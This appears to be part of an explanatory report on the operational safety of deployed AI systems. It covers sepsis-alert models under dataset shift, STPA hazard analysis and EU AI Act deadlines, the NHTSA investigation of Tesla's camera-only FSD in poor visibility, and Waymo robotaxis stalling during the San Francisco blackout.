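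A more sophisticated model could make the problem worse. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so most patients without a result are fine, and a model can learn to treat a missing result as a sign of health. During an outage, results are missing for everyone, including the sickest patients. The outage changes what a missing value means, which is a form of concept drift. Hospital data do contain such patterns. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite research in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did.

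The hospital could derive three requirements:

- The software must label missing and outdated results, and must never replace them with normal values.
- The wards must get a warning within five minutes of losing the feed.
- While the feed is down, nurses must screen patients with a paper checklist based on pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure.

The five-minute limit affects the design. The software could wait for an unusually long gap between results, but laboratories have quiet periods. If results arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none for t hours is:

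P(no results) = e^(−λt)

With 60 results an hour, a 15-minute gap has a probability of e^(−15), or about 3 in 10 million, so it almost certainly means an outage. At night, with 12 results an hour, the same gap has a probability of e^(−3), or 5%. The software would have to wait 75 minutes to be equally sure. It would be better if the laboratory's computer sent a short signal every minute, whether or not it had results. This works like the watchdog on a vehicle's processor.

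### A new group of patients

Some months later, the hospital opens a cancer ward. Chemotherapy lowers the white-cell count and can hide other signs of infection, so the signs the model normally uses are less reliable there. The software has not changed since it passed its tests, and every data feed works.

Here the unsafe control action belongs to the committee:

*The AI committee leaves the alerts running unchanged after the patient population has changed, so staff rely on warnings that may no longer identify sepsis.*

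The most likely loss scenario is that nobody told the committee. The hospital's managers saw the ward as a building project, and no procedure connected building projects to the warning system. Rismani and colleagues found missing feedback between teams in all three systems they analysed. Model developers, for example, often use datasets that another group collected, and have no way to ask that group questions or report problems to it.

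The requirements therefore concern the organisation. Managers must notify the committee before they open a ward, change laboratory equipment or update the records software. Before nurses on a new ward start to receive the model's warnings, the committee must compare those warnings with doctors' diagnoses on that ward. A named person must have the authority to switch the warnings off at any hour, and ward staff must know what to do afterwards.

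### When Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital faced this problem in 2020 with a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic changed the hospital's patients and altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model raised false alerts, and the hospital's AI committee, whose chair co-wrote the letter, switched it off in April.

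In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) confirm the date but describe a pause, which came after nurses complained about too many alerts, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. They also counted the same model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. From three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

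Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model became less accurate, and the number of alerts doesn't prove that it did. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts. But losing healthier patients can't raise the total number of alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from new patients or from patients who had become sicker, whether or not the alerts were correct. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis rather than COVID-19.

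Nurses noticed the change here, but a simple chart of the share of patients triggering alerts might have shown it sooner. For eight weeks before the first case, 9% to 10% of patients triggered an alert each day. The share rose to 11% in the second week of the outbreak, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. An operator tracking this share could have noticed the change about a week before Michigan's pause, although these figures are averages and Michigan's own chart may have looked different.

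### From design to release

Systems-safety engineers repeat the analysis at each stage of a system's life because different mistakes become possible and because early corrections are easier to make. At the design stage, the sepsis team has only a diagram, so adding a signal from the laboratory is easy. The team also decides which inputs the system requires and who takes over when they are missing.

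During data collection, the team should record when each result arrived and why any result is missing. It should keep records of past outages rather than delete them as bad data, because it needs them to test the fallback. It also has to check what each input really measures. Rismani and colleagues list it as an unsafe control action to choose input variables that already contain doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

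University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of Epic's sepsis model using records from 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Across predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 87% of the time. When the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The model seems to have relied partly on doctors' suspicions, which were reflected in the tests and treatments they ordered. The doctors were in effect one of its components, and it would lose their input whenever they were too busy to order tests.

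During validation, the team should cut the laboratory feed for every patient over several hours, as a real outage would, and measure the effect. Deleting results at random would not reproduce an outage, because each patient would still have some recent values. Suppose the model identifies 80 out of 100 sepsis patients with all its inputs but only 45 without laboratory results, while the nurses' checklist identifies 60. The hospital should then switch to the checklist during an outage, even though the model still identifies some patients. A rehearsal on a real ward would show whether nurses notice the warning and can find the checklist.

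Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before release, so that it makes predictions clinicians don't see. This also gives a cleaner test, because the predictions can't influence treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) evaluated a version whose alerts were active, and warns that the alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures, which may have changed the scores. Even so, the model missed too many cases to be useful in two county emergency departments, and random alerts would have done about as well at ruling sepsis out. The study concludes that each hospital needs to validate such models itself. This would require a lot of separate testing, since more than half of US hospitals use the product, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

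### Monitoring, equipment changes and retirement

A released model can get worse without any sudden event. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Out of every 100 patients, 11 had sepsis. The model missed one more of these 11 than it had when tested on patients from 2008 to 2010, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A model adapted with a representative method, which added 1,500 recent samples without diagnoses to the training data, missed about as many sepsis cases as a model simply trained on data up to 2016.

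The monitoring period has to suit the problem. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) looked for changes in hospital data with a 14-day rolling window. That is reasonable for detecting a new group of patients, but a three-hour laboratory outage takes up less than 1% of the window and would barely change its averages, so the hospital also needs the minute-by-minute signal.

Scheduled checks also miss changes that happen between them, so the hospital should repeat its analysis after certain events. Finlayson and colleagues collected examples of what such events have done to predictive models or their data:

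| Trigger for a new analysis | What happened |
|---|---|
| New records software | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate |
| New diagnostic codes | One in six categories of diagnosis changed in frequency by more than 20% at once |
| Use at other hospitals | A cataract system's accuracy fell from over 98% to under 89% |
| New payment rules | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, almost overnight |
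| Different working habits | A skin-cancer classifier's specificity varied by up to 40% with surgeons' pen marks |

In the first example, the hospital's new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, though nothing had changed for the patients. The model worked again once researchers adjusted its inputs.

Engineers can't easily predict which equipment changes will matter. Finlayson and colleagues warn about more sensitive tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, because the new tests can be positive in patients who haven't had a heart attack. But *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no shift in the data at two hospitals that upgraded their troponin tests. It did find shifts at another hospital when the frequency of two other blood tests changed. This supports using both a list of triggers and continuous monitoring, since engineers relying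 only on a list would have checked the troponin upgrades, found nothing, and might have missed the change in the other tests.

The hospital should analyse the system's retirement separately. After five years of alerts, the nurses may be out of practice at spotting sepsis unaided, and a staffing program may have started to use the risk scores without the committee's knowledge. The hospital should find out who depends on the system, retrain the nurses and run the old and new arrangements side by side for a time. An emergency shutdown like Michigan's leaves no time for these steps, so the hospital has to prepare for one while the system is still working.

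### What European law requires

The EU AI Act makes much of this compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk continuously throughout the system's lifecycle. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and update the analysis with data from use. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in service.

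The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* gives safely interrupting the system as an example of a fail-safe plan. For the sepsis system, interruption is only safe if the nurses know about it, since they could otherwise take the lack of alerts to mean that every patient is healthy.

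*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these robustness provisions. One difficulty is that "as resilient as possible" sets no minimum, so a hospital can't tell from it whether five minutes or five hours is an acceptable time to detect a lost feed.

Articles 9 and 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The second date would probably apply to the sepsis system. The amendment did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only on those dates, so the duty seems to have little practical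 effect before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

The amendment also exempts many existing systems. A provider that put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to that design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A test based on design changes suits the sepsis example badly, because the new danger came from a cancer ward while the design stayed the same. Driverless vehicles mostly come under vehicle-approval law instead of these provisions.

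Providers who follow the official European standards will be legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies have missed two deadlines for writing them. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

### International standards and guidance

Other standards already offer more practical help, though for different readers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends functional safety and SOTIF to AI in road vehicles. It covers testing, monitoring in service and the choice of training data. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts general risk management to AI in any industry and relates it to the stages of a system's life. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk.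 It includes procedures for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended and for retiring systems safely.

Schnitzer and colleagues consider the NIST framework and the general ISO guidance too abstract to put into practice easily. A hospital could follow either and still fill missing results with normal values, because neither includes instructions to check for that mistake. STPA is more useful for finding it, but no standard can guarantee that analysts will examine the right part of the system.

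### Time, judgement and completeness

Critics object that this kind of analysis is slow. Even a small diagram for the sepsis system might contain six control actions, each of which can go wrong in four ways. If the analysts also consider whether each of five inputs is working and which of three patient groups is on the ward, they get:

6 × 4 × 2^5 × 3 = 2,304 combinations

They will examine perhaps thirty and have to use judgement to choose them. A software agent makes this harder, since nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams for three systems. Analysing one of these, an image generator for storyboards, took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. A company that updates its model every week can't repeat all this work for every update, which is why the triggers matter.

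The results also depend on who does the analysis. In Rismani and colleagues' study, the lead author carried out the analyses, then checked them against the literature and with specialists. Another analyst might have drawn the boundaries differently. Rismani and colleagues say their loss scenarios are not exhaustive.

A hospital could estimate how much its analysts missed by asking two teams to work separately. If one team finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

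N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, the formula gives an estimated total of 40. The teams have found 36 between them, so about four remain. But the formula assumes that the teams miss hazards independently. Two teams with the same training will tend to miss the same hazards, which makes the estimate of four too low.

It is also uncertain how much more STPA finds than older methods. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2014) applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found the causes in the existing fault tree as well as others missing from it, although some of the researchers had helped to develop STPA. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019) used both methods on the same collision-avoidance system for cars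 and got similar results. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani and colleagues, 2023) applied both to text-to-image models, and each revealed social and ethical hazards, which neither was designed to find. These studies don't establish that STPA finds more of the hazards in a learned model. A convincing test would need separate teams of similar skill working on the same system.

STPA also doesn't rank the hazards it finds because, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) point out in *The Missing Variable*, it identifies risks without evaluating them. The usual method of evaluation combines each accident scenario with its likelihood and consequences, but has no explicit term for how well people, software and organisation work together. Flehmig et al. find the same omission in ISO/IEC 23894.

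Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a ship-fuelling station where an AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Adding a monitor and a check on the input data reduces the number of missed leaks, so the calculated risk falls, even if the operators haven't been trained to use the new equipment. They propose multiplying the risk by a factor between 0 and 2, where values below 1 mean that the people, the technology and the organisation suit each other well. This makes assessors less likely to overlook the human side, but the paper doesn't give a tested formula for the factor. If one assessor chose 0.8 and another chose 1.2 for the same station, the second would calculate a risk 50% higher, and they would have no measurement to show which value was right.

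Supporters of systems analysis can reply that no other method proves an analysis complete either. The shuttle's fault tree gave a precise answer even though the team had forgotten about fog, and a sensor test covers only the failures that someone chose to simulate. STPA at least makes analysts consider the nurse, the laboratory and the committee, and it can do so before any code is written. But written requirements protect people only when they are put into practice, so the hospital still needs the minute-by-minute signal, a checklist that works without the laboratory, and someone on duty overnight who is allowed to switch off the alerts.

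## Can an AI system tell when its sensors have degraded?

A model trained on poor images can handle some of them, but it will eventually get one too poor to use, and something has to detect this. Engineers who rely on operating limits want a monitor that detects it early enough for the vehicle to slow down or hand over control. Supporters of redundancy think the most reliable monitor is a second kind of sensor. If radar detects a car where the camera shows empty road, that is good evidence that the camera has missed it.

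Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. FSD relies on cameras alone, so its software has to judge from the images themselves whether they are good enough. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether it does this reliably.

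### The same picture with and without a car

A camera facing a low sun still delivers its frames on time, with every pixel value within the permitted range, but the frames have a bright patch where the road meets the sky. If a stopped car is inside the patch, the frame may be almost identical to one of an empty road. Software that receives the same pixels in both cases gives the same answer, however much it has been trained.

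Fog removes the difference gradually. A standard approximation for the contrast between a dark object and the fog behind it is:

contrast = original contrast × e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a car keeps 41% of its contrast at 30 metres and 17% at 60 metres.

Software can still estimate how far away it *would* notice a car, if there were one. Lane markings fade out at a measurable distance, for example, or the car ahead disappears without having turned off. This estimate matters because it changes what an empty-looking road implies. Suppose there is a car on the stretch ahead one time in five, and in clear air the camera system detects 99% of such cars. If it reports nothing, the probability that a car is there anyway is:

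0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8) = 0.25%

If the system detects only 20% of cars in dense fog, the probability that a car is present when it reports "no car" is 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8), or about 17%. The detector's output is the same in both cases, but the risk is 67 times as high in the fog.

The visibility estimate comes from the same pixels as the list of cars, so glare or dust can spoil both at once, as a common-cause failure. A road without markings also gives few clues about visibility. Out-of-distribution scores may not help much, since a low sun is ordinary and the training data probably contain plenty of it. Degraded training images are also hard to label, because a person looking at a picture of a hidden car sees an empty road too.

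Some evidence of poor visibility comes from outside the camera image. A car can use the time, its position and its heading to calculate when the sun will be in front of the camera, and it can get fog reports from a weather service. Neither method can predict the dust behind a lorry.

### Why Tesla removed radar

Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America in May 2021. Electrek reported that Tesla warned some driver-assistance features would be limited at first. Tesla also stopped using the radars in some cars it had already sold. In a service bulletin, it called the front radar "unnecessary" on 2021 and 2022 Model S cars with newer software and instructed technicians to disconnect it.

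Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave his reasons for dropping radar in April 2021 posts that appear in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*. He wrote that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more bits per second than radar or lidar, and that radar must "meaningfully increase signal/noise" to be worth the complexity of integrating it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes later private messages in which he wrote that vision had become so good "that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that a car would probably be safer without it. He has also argued publicly that when sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to rely on, and that this ambiguity adds more risk than the extra sensor removes.

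The point about bits is weak when applied to visibility. An uncompressed grey frame takes up as many bits as a clear one, and in fog the most useful information may be a single number, the distance to the car ahead. The point about conflicts is much better, but it depends on the quality of the radar. In the same messages, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this subject, replies that high-resolution radars already existed then and are now common. It also mentions reports that Tesla's engineers warned Musk about cameras blinded by rain or sun.

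According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla described a breakthrough in its April 2025 earnings call called "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. The idea is to skip the processing that normally turns a sensor's raw measurements into a picture for human eyes. A sensor might distinguish 4,096 levels of brightness and an ordinary picture only 256, so in the simplest conversion 16 levels become one. A car ten levels darker than the glare around it could vanish from the picture but still be present in the raw data.

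This should help with some glare, but "eliminates" seems too strong. Once a pixel has reached its maximum, the raw value contains no more detail than the picture does. Fog sets a different limit, because the number of photons reaching a pixel varies at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average typically varies by about 100 (the square root), or 1%. If fog has reduced a car's contrast to 0.5%, software has to average over many pixels to detect the car, and a more distant car covers fewer pixels.

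Tesla has not changed its approach. In an investor update, Tesla (2025) said its Robotaxi service, launched in Austin that June, uses "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". In a car with no driver, the software also has to act on any warning it produces.

### What a second kind of sensor adds

Nearly all other companies working on driverless vehicles add radar and laser sensors (lidar) to their cameras to detect more in the dark and in poor visibility (Fortune, 2024). Radar is more useful than lidar in fog. Its waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through with little loss, whereas fog scatters the light that lidar uses. Sun glare doesn't interfere with radar, and radar directly measures the speed of the vehicle ahead.

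A radar doesn't directly detect that a camera is blinded. On an empty road in fog, both sensors detect nothing, so their outputs agree. The outputs differ only once there is something to detect, but by then the radar has already detected it.

Checking sensors against each other can produce false conflicts. Older car radars measure height poorly, so a metal bridge over the road can look like a stopped lorry in the lane. Braking for every bridge would endanger the traffic behind, but a car that ignores stationary radar echoes will also ignore some stopped lorries.

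Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 100 on a clear day, and each reports one that isn't there every 10,000 kilometres. In fog, the camera misses 80 in 100 and the radar still misses 1. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule has these effects:

| The car brakes when | Missed on a clear day | Missed in fog | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera reports an obstacle | 1% | 80% | Every 10,000 km |
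| Either sensor does | 0.01% | 0.8% | Every 5,000 km |
| Both sensors do | 2% | 80% | Almost never |

Musk is right that neither way of combining the sensors improves on the camera in every column. With a poor radar that reports a phantom obstacle every 500 kilometres, the "either" rule would make the car brake for nothing about every 480 kilometres, and most drivers would switch the system off. But the benefit in fog is a hundredfold, so even a mediocre radar is hard to dismiss where fog is a concern.

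When sensors disagree, the software can also slow the car gently and alert the driver without deciding which sensor is right. Boeing's revised software similarly switches MCAS off when two sensors disagree, without working out which is wrong. Driving software can also rely more on the radar when the camera's visibility estimate is low. Fusion models are meant to learn this kind of weighting, but one with ordinary training detected nothing once its lidar was gone, so adding a sensor can create a new dependency. Companies that use several kinds of sensor publish little about how often their sensors conflict, which makes Musk's claim hard for outsiders to check.

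Safety raters responded immediately when Tesla removed a sensor their ratings had relied on. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" from the affected cars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its highest award, Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press. NHTSA stopped listing the cars as having features such as automatic emergency braking. These decisions are not evidence of additional crashes.

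### What NHTSA found

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, citing four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754, and the number of crashes rose from four to nine. One person died and another was injured. The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

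In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicles are the type of object radar detects best. Pedestrians are harder for radar to detect, so it is less clear that the old radar would have helped in a crash involving one.

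Tesla built its degradation detection system, the software meant to recognise a blinded camera, when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

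The NHTSA summary that opened the second stage extends the concern to the updated system. The agency didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents, which could be more informative than the first nine if the cars involved were running the update.

A warning just before impact leaves the driver no time to act. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs the average 2.7 seconds to take over travels 82 metres before braking, then another 93 metres to stop at 5 metres per second squared, so the alert has to come 175 metres before a stationary car. If visibility is 100 metres, the system has to respond to the fog before it has trouble detecting the car, either by alerting the driver well in advance or by slowing to about 75 km/h, the highest speed at which the driver could take over and stop within 100 metres.

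### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. Several go straight to the question of self-detection:

- Which kinds of poor visibility does the system recognise and drive through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which can it not recognise at all?
- How much time passes between the first appearance of fog or glare, its recognition, the alert and the handover?
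- At what distance can the sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare?
- How often were two versions of the "Vision Failsafe" software right and wrong, and how many fog, glare and dust images did Tesla train and test them on?
- What has Tesla changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and did those changes lead the system to miss more real hazards?

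The request about false braking matters for the sensor dispute. Removing radar eliminates one source of false alarms, because there are no radar readings to conflict with the cameras. But a camera-only car still has a threshold for when visibility is too poor. Setting it low causes needless slowing and alerts, while setting it high causes the car to miss fog.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Even perfect detection would do little good if the driver didn't notice the alert. In the same letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. The driver is the system's backup, and a driver who believes the whiteout claim has less reason to take over in a whiteout.

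The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related messages, tests and safety assessments. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. This may be true, but the contents are not public, so Electrek is relying on the title.

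Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

The answers may not become public. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an earlier submission, arguing that competitors could learn from it how FSD works in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another answer that has no public version.

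### What nine crashes cannot show

We can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, because the public record doesn't show how many miles those cars drove with FSD in fog or glare. The 3.2 million includes every car in which anyone has ever activated FSD, whether for one trip or every day. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but that figure alone doesn't separate foggy miles from clear ones.

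The pattern of late and missing alerts is also weaker evidence against the system than it looks. Suppose FSD cars meet 100,000 spells of bad visibility, the system gives a timely warning in 99% of them, and every warned driver avoids a crash. If 1 in 100 of the remaining 1,000 spells ends in a crash, there will be ten crashes, all without a timely warning. A much worse system that warned in only 90% of spells would produce 100 crashes, again all without a timely warning. Investigators who look only at crashes will find failed alerts in both cases. The nine crashes do show that the system can miss common conditions, with fatal results.

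The true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection fault that it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA (2025). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions in the federal records also limit what the public can learn about individual crashes.

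There is also no comparison fleet to show whether radar would have prevented these crashes. Human drivers crash in fog too, and the same Teslas might have crashed even with radar. Tesla came close to an experiment when it switched existing Model S cars from radar to camera data, because the same cars drove before and after the switch. But the driving software also changed, so a difference in crashes might not be due to the loss of radar.

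Even with perfect records, crash counts would take a long time to settle this. If a fleet is expected to have nine crashes over some mileage, chance alone could easily produce anything from four to fifteen. If radar halves the crash rate in poor visibility, a comparison of two fleets driving equal distances in those conditions, with and without radar, would need about 70 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

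Measuring the warnings directly would be faster. Engineers could fit radar and a visibility meter to a few hundred test cars, let the camera software drive under supervision, and record whether and when it raised an alert each time visibility fell below a set distance. They could then replay the recordings with the radar data added, and count the missed hazards and false alarms with and without radar. On a test track, 300 runs in artificial fog with no late warnings would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 1%.

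Tesla's counts of correct and incorrect failsafe decisions could provide part of this evidence, depending on how Tesla decided which images were degraded. If people labelled the camera images by eye, they would mark the road as empty when glare hid a car, and the missing alert would count as correct.

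## Is stopping safe when many vehicles stop at once?

A Tesla with blinded cameras can alert its driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. When a robotaxi's software has low confidence in what to do, the car usually stops and requests help from a remote assistant. This is often the safest choice for a single car on a quiet street. But a blackout or a lost network connection can stop dozens of cars at once. They can then block buses, ambulances and one another, which may put the city in more danger even if each car is unlikely to crash.

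The usual definition of a minimal risk condition covers the risk of a crash but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind the stopped vehicle. Companies that rely on stopping argue that a car does much less harm by waiting when it is unsure than by guessing wrong. Failures in San Francisco and Wuhan give some idea of the harm that waiting can cause.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, though, the software first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for an answer.

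Waymo (2026) described the day in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The city replied in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on fire, police and emergency records. The two filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
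| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units |
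| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of nearly two per vehicle. The Commission defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Several accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

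More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. According to KQED, Waymo staff or tow trucks retrieved vehicles 62 times. Waymo knew of two more vehicles that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. Waymo also says that ordinary congestion, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stoppages.

The 96% figure would be more reassuring if it were reported with how long each car waited, because a car that waited two minutes and one that waited 40 minutes both count as having driven on. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its detailed stoppage data, so the city can't check how long Waymo's cars blocked particular streets.

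The city's records show part of what happened. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and most of the calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. But dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

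From 2 pm to midnight, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these figures are much too low because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. It also says it often can't separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout in its records.

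The delays on Waymo's side don't explain everything. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the surge in requests. The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response.

### How requests for help piled up

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Even if all 1,593 stoppages were at dark signals, that would be fewer than one for every four crossings. The software could therefore handle most of these junctions, but too many cars sent confirmation requests at the same time.

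An illustrative example shows how quickly this gets out of hand. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Suppose that all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they clear 70 requests a minute. (Waymo's real handling times and request rates may be quite different.) On a normal evening, 50 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait. During a blackout, 90 arrive:

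backlog = (90 − 70) × minutes since the surge began

wait for a new request = backlog / 70

After half an hour with 80% more requests than usual, 600 requests are waiting, and the delay for a new one has grown from seconds to 8.6 minutes. If requests then fall back to 50 a minute, the operators need another half-hour to clear the backlog, so a 30-minute surge causes delays for an hour.

Stalled cars also create more work. They slow the traffic around them, and other robotaxis then get stuck and ask for help too. Say that every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute:

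growth in backlog per minute = 90 − 70 + backlog / 20

The backlog now reaches 400 after about 14 minutes and nearly 1,400 after half an hour, and it may no longer clear when the power comes back. With 400 cars waiting, the 50 normal requests and 20 extra ones take up all of the operators' time. Above 400, the backlog keeps growing even after the power returns. A real backlog would level off eventually, because a car already waiting doesn't send new requests. But the example suggests that a fleet manager may have only minutes to act before the backlog sustains itself.

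Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

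The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received most of its reports after that. Suspending a service stops new trips, but the cars already on the street still have to leave it, and many of them needed help from the same overloaded operators. The blackout had also cut power at Waymo's facilities. The same event had disabled the signals, disrupted the places where cars could go, and increased the demand for ambulances.

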